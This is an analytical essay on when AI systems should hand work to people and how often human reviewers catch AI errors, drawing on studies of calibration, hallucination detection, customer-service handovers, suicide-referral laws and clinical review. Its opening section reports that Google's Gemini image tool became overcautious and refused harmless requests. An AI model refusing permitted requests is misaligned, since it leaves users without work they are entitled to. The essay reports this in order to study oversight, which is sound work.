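Correcting a pattern across many images can introduce errors into single images. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to make pictures of people, three weeks after launching it. MobileSyrup reported that Gemini had produced a racially diverse group when asked for German soldiers of the Nazi era, and had added people who were not white to pictures of the American Founding Fathers. Raghavan (2024) gave Google's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*.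 The company had tuned the system to show a range of people, which makes sense for a request like "someone walking a dog", but had not accounted for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Users could spot the false soldiers in a single picture because they knew some history, but any one user would have found it much harder to notice the skew that Google was trying to prevent.

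Visitors to the careers website cannot usefully appeal as individuals against a skewed set of pictures. A girl who sees ten male scientists is affected, but replacing one picture after she complains would hardly change what the generator draws for everyone else. Somebody has to examine a sample of the generator's images, and the company that runs it is best placed to do so because it can make thousands of test images cheaply.

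Predictive systems can also be biased in ways that no single result reveals. A woman who is refused a loan can't tell from that refusal alone whether the lender refuses women more often than similar men. But the lender has all the applications and results, and a reviewer can still reconsider her case. With image generators, each user typically sees only their own images, and there may be no individual case to reconsider.

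### Disputed labels and checkable text

The difference between the two kinds of system is also smaller than the fraud example suggested. The agency based its error rates on investigators' findings, which can be wrong. Some of the 9,800 claims it counted as honest may have been frauds that nobody looked into, and a claimant whom investigators wrongly accused would count as one of the program's successes. The gap between the record and the truth is wider in criminal justice. Designers who want to predict crime often have to use arrests instead, although police don't arrest everyone who commits a crime and sometimes arrest people who haven't. A precise error rate may therefore measure how often a program agrees with a flawed record.

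A claimant can still ask a reviewer to decide whether she committed fraud. That question may be hard to answer, but both of them know what they are arguing about. A claimant who objects that a summary is misleading, even though its statements are true, first has to persuade the reviewer that this counts as an error.

Some generation tasks have an exact right answer. Amit and colleagues built their tests from such tasks, including multiplying tables of numbers and predicting what a computer program will print, so that software could mark every item without a human judge. Quotations, like the false one in the Canadian refugee decision, can be just as easy to check.

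However, output can pass an exact check and still be unfit for use. Relins and Birks cite Rein (2025), who found that generated code that passed its automated tests was often still unusable. Similarly, a genuine quotation can mislead if it comes from a dissenting judge.

Most official letters contain both details that have one right answer and text that could acceptably be written in many ways. In a letter refusing benefits, the agency can look up the claimant's name, the amount and the appeal deadline. A reviewer can judge the paragraph explaining the refusal only by reading it alongside the claimant's file.

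## When a generative system should hand over to a person

A claimant who gets a letter with the wrong appeal deadline has no reason to ask to speak to a person. To protect her, the agency needs a rule for sending some letters and conversations to a caseworker before anyone complains. For a predictive system, that rule can be written in one line.

### The rule for a fraud flag

Suppose a wrong answer from the agency's fraud detection program costs $200 on average, counting the claimant's losses as well as the agency's, and a caseworker can decide the claim for $12. If the program is right with probability p, relying on it costs an average of (1 − p) × $200 per claim. The agency should hand the claim over when

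(1 − p)L > h

where L is the cost of a wrong answer and h is the cost of the person. With these figures, it should hand over every claim for which p is below 0.94, because a 6 percent chance of losing $200 costs as much as the caseworker.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, proved that 1 − h/L is the only threshold that minimizes the expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. They assume the person's answer is always right. If the caseworker is right only 97 percent of the time, each handover has an additional expected loss of $6, and the threshold falls to 0.91.

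The threshold depends heavily on whose losses the agency counts. If the agency ignores the claimant's losses and counts only the $20 in staff time that a wrong flag costs it, the threshold drops to 0.40, and the program keeps some claims that it is more likely than not to get wrong. Under the White House's proportionality test, human involvement should increase with the harm an error would do, but the formula has that effect only if L includes the harm to the claimant.

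The rule also needs a calibrated p, which means that about 94 percent of the claims the program gives a 94 percent chance of being right turn out right. If the program reports 95 percent but is right only 88 percent of the time, it keeps those claims at an expected cost of $24 each, twice the price of a caseworker. The agency can check calibration on old claims and adjust the threshold.

Language models are often badly calibrated even when choosing between two answers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models tasks such as predicting whether a lender had approved a loan, then had each model choose whether to act on its prediction or pass the case to a person. How often the models passed cases on implied that they overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. They also differed in how cautious they were. When told how accurate a prediction was likely to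 be, GPT-5-mini kept most cases above about 53 percent, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, passed most on until the figure reached 91 percent. Today's best models are much stronger than these eight, but an agency would still have to measure its own model's threshold, since neither size nor family predicted it.

Training can teach a model to compare p, the likely accuracy of a prediction, with a threshold. After training on worked examples, one small model made the right choice in almost every test, including on a kind of decision it had not trained on. But the prompt had to state p. Without it, the model generated its own figure and chose correctly only about 84 percent of the time.

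### Why a letter has no single probability

The probabilities that a language model calculates as it writes measure how likely a wording is, so they can't replace p. The model divides probability between "You have thirty days to appeal" and "Your appeal is due within thirty days", so each can get a low probability even if the model would give the same deadline every time. A wrong deadline, such as "sixty days", may get a high probability just because many other programs' letters contain it. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, found that methods relying on word-level probabilities tend to flag too many statements as hallucinations.

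A letter also makes many claims at once. Even if each claim is 99 percent reliable, a letter with 20 claims has only about an 82 percent chance of being entirely right. That is below the 94 percent threshold, so an agency that treated any error as a $200 loss would send every such letter to a caseworker.

It makes more sense to add up the expected loss from each claim and hand over when

(1 − p₁)L₁ + (1 − p₂)L₂ + … > h

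A misspelled street name may cost almost nothing. But if a wrong deadline would cost the claimant $2,000 in benefits, a 1 percent chance of that error is an expected loss of $20, which is enough by itself to justify a check that costs $12. Expected losses from different errors can be added together even when the errors are linked. However, the agency lacks a reliable estimate of how likely each important claim is to be wrong.

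### Asking the same question ten times

Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues proposed for this purpose in 2024, avoids the problem of wording. The agency has the model answer the same question several times, with some randomness in how it chooses its words. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, putting two answers together if each implies the other. Finally, the agency measures how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

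*HalluScan* (2026) gives the standard formula, H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. Suppose the agency asks for the appeal deadline ten times, and seven answers say thirty days, two say sixty and one says ninety. The entropy is

(0.7 × 0.357) + (0.2 × 1.609) + (0.1 × 2.303) ≈ 0.80

The unit is the nat, which means the formula uses natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would score 2.30, the maximum, and ten with the same meaning would score zero.

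A score of 0.80 is not the probability that the model is wrong. To estimate that probability, the agency would have to test the method on questions whose answers it knows and count how often the model was wrong at each level of entropy.

The more serious problem is that ten identical answers score zero even if all ten are wrong. If the model has learned another program's sixty-day deadline and repeats it every time, the letter goes out unchecked. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) reports that such errors stay as common, or become more common, as models get larger, and that all four types of detector it tested struggled with them. Adding evidence from a second model helped, presumably because two models are less likely to have learned the same mistake.

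*Semantic Energy* (2025) addresses the same weakness by replacing the probabilities with an energy score borrowed from physics. Where semantic entropy indicated confidence, the new score was on average more than 13 percent better at ranking wrong answers as more suspicious than right ones. That would help an agency decide which letters to check first, but the agency would still need a threshold for handing a letter to a person.

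Other recent work adapts the method to long texts. Chakrabarti tested individual claims by having the model write 25 other responses to the same prompt and recording whether each one supported the claim, contradicted it or did neither. This gives each claim its own score, but the agency has to generate 25 extra letters to check one. Probes, which are small programs that learn to predict errors from a model's internal activity, require less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes newer probes that work on long texts without repeated sampling.

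A probe needs access to the model's internals, which an agency that rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have. The agency could use a second, open model to estimate how uncertain the text looks, but *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that this measures the second model's uncertainty instead of the first's. Methods that score the claims in a text also can't directly flag an omission, such as a summary leaving out one of an asylum claimant's two detentions, because there is no claim to score.

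### How often models guess

A model can also trigger a handover by responding "I don't know". The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models give this response, using a set of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version of the set, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics.

In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a "hallucination rate" of 59 percent at its highest effort setting, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). This means that when the model did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59 percent of the time and a partial answer or a refusal the rest of the time. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaves correct answers out of the calculation, so the rate is not the share of all answers that were wrong.

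Other models guess much less. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the October rate at 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's newer model therefore guesses more often than its predecessor.

A low hallucination rate can mean fewer right answers. On the September version of the test, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon answered 50 percent of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 15 percent. GPT-6 Astra answered 63 percent correctly and had a rate of 51 percent. The handover rule lets us compare the two models if every partial answer or refusal goes to a person.

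| Per 100 questions, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 63 | 50 |
| Wrong | About 19 | About 8 |
| Partial answers and refusals | About 18 | About 42 |
| Total cost if an error costs $200 and a handover $12 | About $3,990 | About $2,010 |

At these prices, the model that answers fewer questions correctly costs about half as much to use. GPT-6 Astra would be cheaper only if a wrong answer cost less than about $26.

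The agency should not apply these figures directly to its letters, because the test measures the knowledge stored in a model, whereas an office can give the model its own rules to consult. Rates also depend on the questions. Argon's rate fell from 15 to 4 percent within a month, during which Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. GPT-6 Astra's rate barely changed.

### Do customer service agents hand over at the right time?

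When a chatbot says it doesn't know, the customer is no better off unless a person takes over. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a sensible definition of a handover in its testing. A reply counts if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket that a person will handle, or says that a person will get in touch. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count.

An automated agent can hand over too often or too rarely, so testers usually report two figures. Precision is the share of the agent's handovers that were justified, and recall is the share of cases needing a handover that the agent handed over. An agent that hands over every case has perfect recall but poor precision. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests whether agents ask a person for missing information, combines the two figures so that an agent can't score well by asking about everything.

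The best field evidence comes from Taobao, the Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an experiment that the company ran in August 2024 with 647 customer service workers. About half supervised an AI agent that handled standard requests, and the rest dealt with every chat themselves. An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker when the agent couldn't handle a request or the customer seemed upset. Workers could also step in on their own initiative.

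The researchers matched each of the AI agent's 11,069 chats with a similar one that a person had handled from the start.

| Why a person took over | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm found the request too hard | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm found the customer upset | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 points | Down 0.93 |
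| Worker chose to step in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers who took over a difficult request did about as well as those who had handled it from the start, but needed more time. With upset customers, workers who took over did clearly worse. They replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and offered fewer solutions. Wang and colleagues think the handover came too late, after customers had become so frustrated that workers saw little point in trying.

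That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Alibaba randomly assigned workers to the AI agent but did not randomize when handovers happened. Customers who got angry may have had worse problems than the customers they were matched with, and workers may have stepped in early where they expected to succeed. Pay could also have contributed, since workers' pay depended on volume for these chats but included a quality bonus for others.

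Most AI agents now in use are more capable than Alibaba's was in 2024. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) reports that one company replaced a scripted support bot with a language model and monitored the results for four weeks in 2026. The share of conversations handled without an operator rose from 63 to 81 percent. Fewer customers came back within 48 hours (29 percent, down from 34), which suggests that the model was not simply keeping people away from operators. But negative ratings rose slightly, from 18.8 to 20.4 percent. A 48-hour window would also miss the worst errors, because a claimant who wrongly believes she has sixty days to appeal might not contact the agency again until day forty-five.

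Counting how often an agent mentions a human colleague can be misleading too. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports that, in a randomized test of a redesigned assistant, offers to connect the user to a person fell from 9.6 to 2.5 percent of replies. The rate at which people reached a human barely changed, from 8.6 to 8.2 percent. The old assistant apparently made many offers that came to nothing. But a steady rate doesn't show that the right people got through.

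Testers also differ from the human fallback principle on what counts as a mistake. In a simulated airline conversation from *XYEval* (2026), a customer demands compensation for a flight she has already taken. The agent correctly refuses, but transfers her when she insists on a supervisor. *XYEval* calls the transfer unhelpful and treats it as surrender to an aggressive user. That is a fair judgment about the compensation, but the customer also asked for a person, and California's customer service act would require a large airline to try to provide one. Training an agent to score well on this example would teach it to ignore such requests.

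Some companies use a second model to decide when to hand over. Researchers at the British bank NatWest built an agent that asks customers about suspected fraud and sends them to the right team. A separate model looks for signs that a customer is vulnerable or wants to stop, and directs those customers to another channel, such as a specialist phone line. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, report precision and recall above 90 percent for this model in the bank's own tests, which used a set of trigger phrases. Real customers may express distress less directly. Another model, which the bank used to grade conversations for empathy and frustration, agreed with human experts only about 60 percent of the time.

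### When a user talks about suicide

The handover rule's dollar figures don't help much when a user tells a chatbot that she wants to die, but the rule still implies that when a life could be lost, even a small chance of a real crisis justifies any response that costs little. The White House wanted a person to be available immediately wherever delay would cause harm. State laws on companion chatbots, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user, require less.

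California's SB 243 bars companies from letting a companion chatbot talk to users unless they maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. According to the wording in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB-243 (Companion chatbots)*, the protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. Wiley Rein's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* compares the law with similar ones in three other states.

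| Law | In force from | Duty when a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York | November 5, 2025 | Detect this and refer the user to a crisis service | Attorney general, up to $15,000 a day |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Refer the user to a crisis service | Injured users can sue |
| Oregon SB 1546 | January 1, 2027 | Detect this and refer the user to a crisis service | Users who suffer a loss can sue |
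| Washington HB 2225 | January 1, 2027 | Detect this and refer the user to a crisis service | Consumer protection law, including private suits |

As Wiley Rein describes them, none of these duties requires the company to supply a person. A chatbot can satisfy the duty to refer by displaying 988, the number of the national suicide and crisis line, although the same reply would fail *SCOPE*'s test for a handover. Lines for Life's *Governor Highlights Oregon Law* describes Oregon's law as requiring companies to "immediately connect" users in crisis to such services. That is a stronger duty than referral, because a user who only sees a number still has to decide to call it.

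The laws also exclude many chatbots that a person in crisis might be using. California's law doesn't cover chatbots used only for customer service (Cooley, *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads*, 2025), and Oregon's bill had a similar exemption (Willamette Week, *New Guardrails for AI Companions Could Be Coming to Oregon*, 2026). Someone who tells her bank's chatbot that she can't live with her debts may therefore get no referral, although banks can still plan for such customers, as NatWest's agent shows.

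A company's detector can miss real crises or raise false alarms, and false alarms are hard to avoid when crises are rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations involve a real risk of suicide. A detector that finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will find 900, miss 100 and raise 9,990 false alarms. Only about one flag in twelve will be right. NatWest's precision figure could also fall if real crises are rarer among its customers than in its test set.

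Showing a hotline notice to a user who doesn't need it may be acceptable, since the user can ignore it. The laws also give companies a reason to show more notices. In California an injured user can claim actual damages or $1,000 per violation, and Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026) gives the same sum for Oregon. Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* advises companies to check who would pay for detection failures. A needless notice costs a company almost nothing. But users who see the hotline number whenever they mention a bad day may stop reading it or avoid mentioning bad days.

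From July 2027, California will require companies to report each year how many referral notices they issued, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text*. This count will not show how often detectors miss users in crisis or raise false alarms. A high number could mean that many users are in crisis or that the detector is oversensitive, and a low one could mean that the detector misses people. Regulators would learn more if companies had clinicians grade a random sample of conversations, with names removed, and published both error rates.

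Having a person read every flagged conversation would come closer to what the White House asked for, but the privacy objection is strong. In the example, staff would read 10,890 conversations, more than nine in ten of them from people who were not at risk. Many people may confide in a chatbot because no person is listening, and some would stop if they knew an employee might read their messages. Software already has to scan the chats because, as News From The States reported, SB 243 requires companies to monitor them for signs of suicidal thoughts. Having a stranger read them is more intrusive, and a chatbot company's moderator may have no training in crisis work.

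A company could avoid most of this by offering to connect the user to a trained counselor in the same window and sharing the conversation only if she agrees. Some crisis services already work by chat, including the youth line that Lines for Life runs in Oregon. The user would reach a person without finding a phone or explaining herself aloud, and no employee would read conversations flagged by mistake. Crisis services would need enough counselors to answer, and the companies sending them users could reasonably help pay for them.

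Some users will decline the offer. To send help to one of them, someone would have to read her messages and locate her without her consent. That is easier to justify when she has described a plan for tonight than when she has said she feels hopeless. Software that only detects the subject of suicide can't distinguish these cases reliably enough to act alone. A trained person should therefore read the conversation before anyone contacts the emergency services, but only in the few cases where the danger appears immediate.

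## What meaningful review requires, and how often reviewers catch errors

A handover rule protects a claimant only if the caseworker who receives her letter notices that the deadline is wrong. Experiments suggest that reviewers often miss such errors, even when they know the subject well and are free to change anything. Regulators mostly judge a review by the reviewer's position and working conditions, and seldom ask how many errors the reviewer finds.

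### What regulators expect of a reviewer

Review is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, competence, information and time to reach a different result. European data protection authorities covered the first three in their 2018 guidelines on Article 22 of the GDPR. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The UK's data protection regulator built on this in guidance that predates the 2025 Act. The regulator expects reviewers to weigh and interpret a system's recommendation, consider other factors, and be able to go against the recommendation.

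Under Article 14 of the AI Act, overseers should also stay alert to automation bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such rules barely address whether people can realistically meet them every time they make a decision.

Review time gets the least attention, and neither the 2018 guidelines nor Article 14 requires a specific amount of it. The AI Act does require organizations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the "necessary support", which ought to include enough time to read the file.

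In the imaginary benefits agency, a caseworker who reviews a fraud flag needs to know the income rules, have access to the claimant's file and have the power to remove the flag. To review a drafted letter, she also needs to know the appeal rules, because the letter covers more topics than the flag, and she needs to be able to rewrite the draft. If the software lets her only approve or reject it, she may approve a letter with one doubtful sentence to avoid starting again.

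Article 14 sets a stricter rule for one predictive use, remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. At least two competent people must normally verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This suits face matching because both people compare the same two faces and answer yes or no. The rule may be harder to apply to a generated summary, since two readers might disagree about whether it contains an error.

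None of these tests sets a required catch rate, the share of real errors in outputs that a reviewer finds. An agency could comply by giving a skilled caseworker full authority, the whole file and enough time, even if she missed most of the errors. The US personnel office's advice on hiring tools has the same weakness, since it relies on an official's independent review without addressing how often such reviews find errors.

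### How review can remove an AI label

The AI Act also has a human review rule specifically for generated content. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(4) has required organizations to label AI-generated text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. They can omit the label if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organization holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

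A city that publishes an AI-generated guide to its new housing rules can therefore either label the guide or have an employee review it and take responsibility for the result. That responsibility can rest with the city, so readers may never learn who checked the text.

The European Commission finalized its guidelines on Article 50 on July 20, 2026. They are not binding, but national regulators will probably follow them. According to Seyfarth Shaw's *European Commission Press Release* (2026), the Commission reads the exception narrowly. A cursory review may not be enough, and organizations should be prepared to show meaningful editorial oversight. Travers Smith's *Is it a bot?* adds that an organization loses the exception if AI makes substantive changes after an editor has signed off. If the city's employee approves the guide and a model then condenses it for the website, someone must review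 the shorter version too, or the city must label it. A spelling check presumably isn't a substantive change.

A voluntary code of practice covers the same labels, and more than 180 organizations had signed it by early August. Signing doesn't prove that a company complies, but Travers Smith expects regulators to look more closely at companies that haven't signed. The firm also advises businesses that rely on the exception to document their reasoning. This would give regulators something to inspect, but a record of when an editor approved a text doesn't show whether she compared it with the rules.

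This exception doesn't cover images, so an organization must disclose that a realistic generated picture is artificial even if an editor has approved it, although artists and satirists may do so less prominently. The difference makes sense because an employee can check the housing guide against the rules and correct it, but a generated picture of a flooded city hall is still artificial after someone has checked it.

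A label warns readers to be careful with the text. The exception removes that warning once an employee has reviewed the text, so readers depend entirely on how well the employee reviewed it. Article 50(4) doesn't help the benefits claimant either way, because an agency that writes to one person isn't publishing text to inform the public.

### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

People miss many errors by predictive systems too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists use a standard scale to rate how suspicious mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first ten images, but the researchers supplied wrong ones for 12 of the next 40.

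Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent of the time when it was wrong. For the most experienced radiologists, the figure fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

The figures for wrong suggestions can be read as catch rates. The most experienced radiologists corrected wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still left more than half uncorrected. Some radiologists may have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen another wrong rating, so the figures may slightly understate how often they noticed a problem.

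In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) classes simulated reading experiments like this one as preliminary evidence and gives more weight to a randomized trial of breast screening in Sweden, with about 106,000 participants. Radiologists who had AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. The two results are compatible because a good screening system is wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and reviewers' low catch rate does less damage when there are few errors to catch.

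Green had already drawn a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies, mostly about predictive tools such as risk assessments, and argued that they require officials to do something people generally can't. In the studies he reviewed, people were poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad, so they often overrode the wrong recommendations. He thought the policies could even do harm, because an agency can defend a flawed tool by pointing to the official who supervises it, and blame the same official when the tool fails.

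Green wanted agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool, and to let the public examine the evidence. His argument is a good reason not to approve an unreliable tool because of an untested human review. It does not justify removing reviewers from a system already in use, since a radiologist who corrects one wrong suggestion in five still helps some patients. An agency buying a letter-writing tool should have to meet Green's standard too, though it would have less research to draw on.

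### Physicians reviewing drafted messages

Several large American health systems use language models to draft replies to patients' messages, and a clinician can edit the drafts before sending them. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues tested how well this review works as a safeguard. In a simulation, they gave 20 primary care physicians 18 drafts to review, four of which contained a false statement or an omission that could harm the patient.

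On average, each physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Biro and colleagues reported that 35 to 45 percent of the faulty drafts went out unedited. These physicians would have passed the legal tests of authority and competence, since they could rewrite any draft and were practicing doctors.

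Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, collected the published figures on how well people detect errors in clinical text. They noted that Biro's physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each. This is surprising because an omission leaves nothing on the page to question. One possible explanation is that a doctor reading a reply about chest pain already expects advice on when to call an ambulance and may notice if it is missing, whereas a caseworker reading an asylum summary doesn't know how many police detentions to expect. Four planted errors are also too few to establish that omissions and factual errors are equally easy to find.

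Frequent editing is not good evidence of careful review. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that clinicians in live pilots used few of the drafts and needed to edit nearly all of those before sending. But a physician who shortens the greeting and softens the last sentence has not necessarily checked the dose.

### What reviewers find when they look for omissions

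Reviewers seem to do better when someone tells them what to look for. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to compare generated summaries with the hospital records or doctor-patient conversations they came from and highlight important content that the summaries had left out. Without software assistance, the clinicians found 50.4 percent of the omissions and took an average of 11.4 minutes per review.

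Fox and colleagues call this figure an optimistic upper bound. The clinicians had the source beside them and knew they were looking for omissions. A caseworker reviewing a stack of letters has to watch for every kind of error.

However, some of the omissions that reviewers "missed" may not have been errors, because Bedi and colleagues used a language model to decide which missing sentences mattered. Two clinicians who labeled a sample of the same material disagreed on some omissions, and the model's labels matched the clinicians' labels slightly less closely than the clinicians' labels matched each other.

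Individual reviewers also differ a great deal, so a patient's protection from errors depends on who checks the report. Fox and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the text alone. The best radiologist found 92 percent of them and the worst 42 percent, with an average of about 62 percent. Finding such words is easier than noticing that a fact is absent.

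### Citations can make wrong answers more convincing

One legal requirement is that reviewers have the relevant information, which many AI tools now try to supply by citing sources. An experiment in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) suggests that citations help reviewers when the model is right but can mislead them when it is wrong.

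Chanda and colleagues had 46 dermatology physicians each answer 16 questions about skin conditions. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a model's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

In 48 cases, the physician had been right and the model was wrong. The physicians kept their own answer in 31 of these cases (64.6 percent). They kept it in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

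These are small numbers, and Chanda and colleagues didn't assign convincing sources at random, so the wrong answers that came with them may have been more plausible to begin with. The overall rate of 64.6 percent is also higher than one would expect in an office, because the physicians had committed to an answer before they saw the model's, while caseworkers who receive a finished draft usually haven't formed their own. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer first.

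The Home Office's asylum summaries had no references to the transcript during the trial. Adding them would help a caseworker check the summary's sentences. It wouldn't help her notice that the summary had left out a detention, because no sentence would refer to the page where the detention is mentioned. She might also read less of the transcript if every line of the summary had a page number.

Reviewers sometimes misjudge which aids help them. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) gave 12 people generated answers about a fictional company and quizzed them on the facts. Participants could open the company's documents with a click. They answered 78.1 percent of the questions correctly without highlighting, 87.5 percent when software colored suspect sentences by type of problem, and 86.9 percent when it also explained each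 warning. Yet they tended to rank the version with explanations as the most useful. These scores don't measure how often participants caught errors, because many of the questions concerned passages with no planted error.

### Does training help?

Regulators rely on training to make reviewers more alert, but training may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial in which a model's wrong advice still misled physicians who had taken AI literacy courses. Knowing that models make mistakes doesn't enable a doctor to identify which answers are wrong.

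Reviewers may also lose the competence that the law requires of them. In a colonoscopy study that Sánchez reviewed, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 percent of examinations before their clinics adopted AI detection and in 22.4 percent afterward. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. If the software did cause it, caseworkers could lose skills in the same way. Someone who has read 500 asylum transcripts knows what an account of detention usually includes, but a new caseworker who starts with summaries may never learn this.

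### The missing comparison

The results so far measure different things, as the table shows.

| Reviewers | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 radiologists | Rate a mammogram correctly despite a wrong suggestion | 20% (inexperienced) to 46% (most experienced) |
| 20 primary care physicians | Correct errors in drafted replies to patients | About 33% |
| 46 dermatology physicians | Keep a right answer when the model gives a wrong one | 65% |
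| 3 clinicians | Find omissions with the source at hand | 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Find missing words in a text | 62% on average |

The physicians' catch rate for drafted messages falls within the radiologists' range for mammograms, but this does not show that generated text is just as easy to review. The reviewers had different training, the errors were not equally obvious, and the physicians had to check a whole message while the radiologists had to get one rating right per image.

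No study has directly compared how often the same reviewers catch a predictive system's errors and a generative system's errors in the same cases. An agency could test this with a few hundred old benefit claims. Caseworkers would see a wrong "likely fraud" label for some claims and a generated summary pointing to the same wrong conclusion for others. The agency would then count how often they decided correctly in each group. If caseworkers did much worse with the summaries, it would be hard to defend using the same review procedure for both.

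Nearly all the evidence also comes from medicine. Clinicians may catch more errors than benefits staff because of their long training, or fewer because they review messages between appointments.

An office can't work out its catch rate from ordinary records, because they don't include the errors that everyone missed. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Bergman and colleagues (2026) in which clinicians found errors in 6.2 percent of AI-generated notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed many errors or the software flagged trivial problems. Asking more experts may not settle it. In another study from the same group, ten clinicians judged whether an automated warning was genuine, and their agreement scored only 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting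 errors, because they know which ones they added.

### Do people and AI do better together?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came from decision tasks, such as diagnosing a patient. Results were significantly better for tasks in which people created something, such as a piece of writing, which might seem to favor human review of generated text.

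The second finding is less solid than the first. Only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the average gain for those tasks was not clearly above zero. All the experiments also appeared by mid-2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

More importantly, the meta-analysis measured the quality of the final result, and a better result can still contain the original error. Suppose assessors score the agency's letters out of 10. Caseworkers alone average 6, the model alone 7, and the two together 8, because the caseworkers make the model's drafts warmer and clearer. If the caseworkers still leave a wrong deadline in place, the claimant who relies on it is no better off.

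Reviewing a finished draft may also have more in common with the decision tasks than the creation tasks. The caseworker decides whether to accept each sentence rather than composing it, roughly as the radiologists did with each suggested rating. In a trial of diagnostic reasoning that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it 74 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. The physicians with access often didn't use the better answer available to them. Someone who can't reliably recognize a good answer will probably have trouble recognizing a bad one too.

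### What a one-third catch rate means for 1,000 drafts

The harm from a low catch rate depends on how many errors reach the reviewer. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study by Chen and colleagues in which GPT-4 drafted replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients. About 7 percent of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

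If physicians base their replies on 1,000 drafts with that error rate, about 70 of the drafts will contain a serious error. If the physicians catch a third of those errors, they will correct about 23 drafts and send the other 47. If they catch 50.4 percent, as the clinicians in Bedi's study did, they will still send about 35.

This illustration is probably too pessimistic about current practice, because GPT-4 is now an old model and clinicians ignored most drafts in the live pilots that Hu and colleagues reviewed. In two of the larger pilots, clinicians reportedly used 12 and 20 percent of drafts. If the physicians used only 200 of the 1,000 drafts, and chose them without regard to quality, about nine serious errors would reach patients. They might well discard the worst drafts, which would lower the number further.

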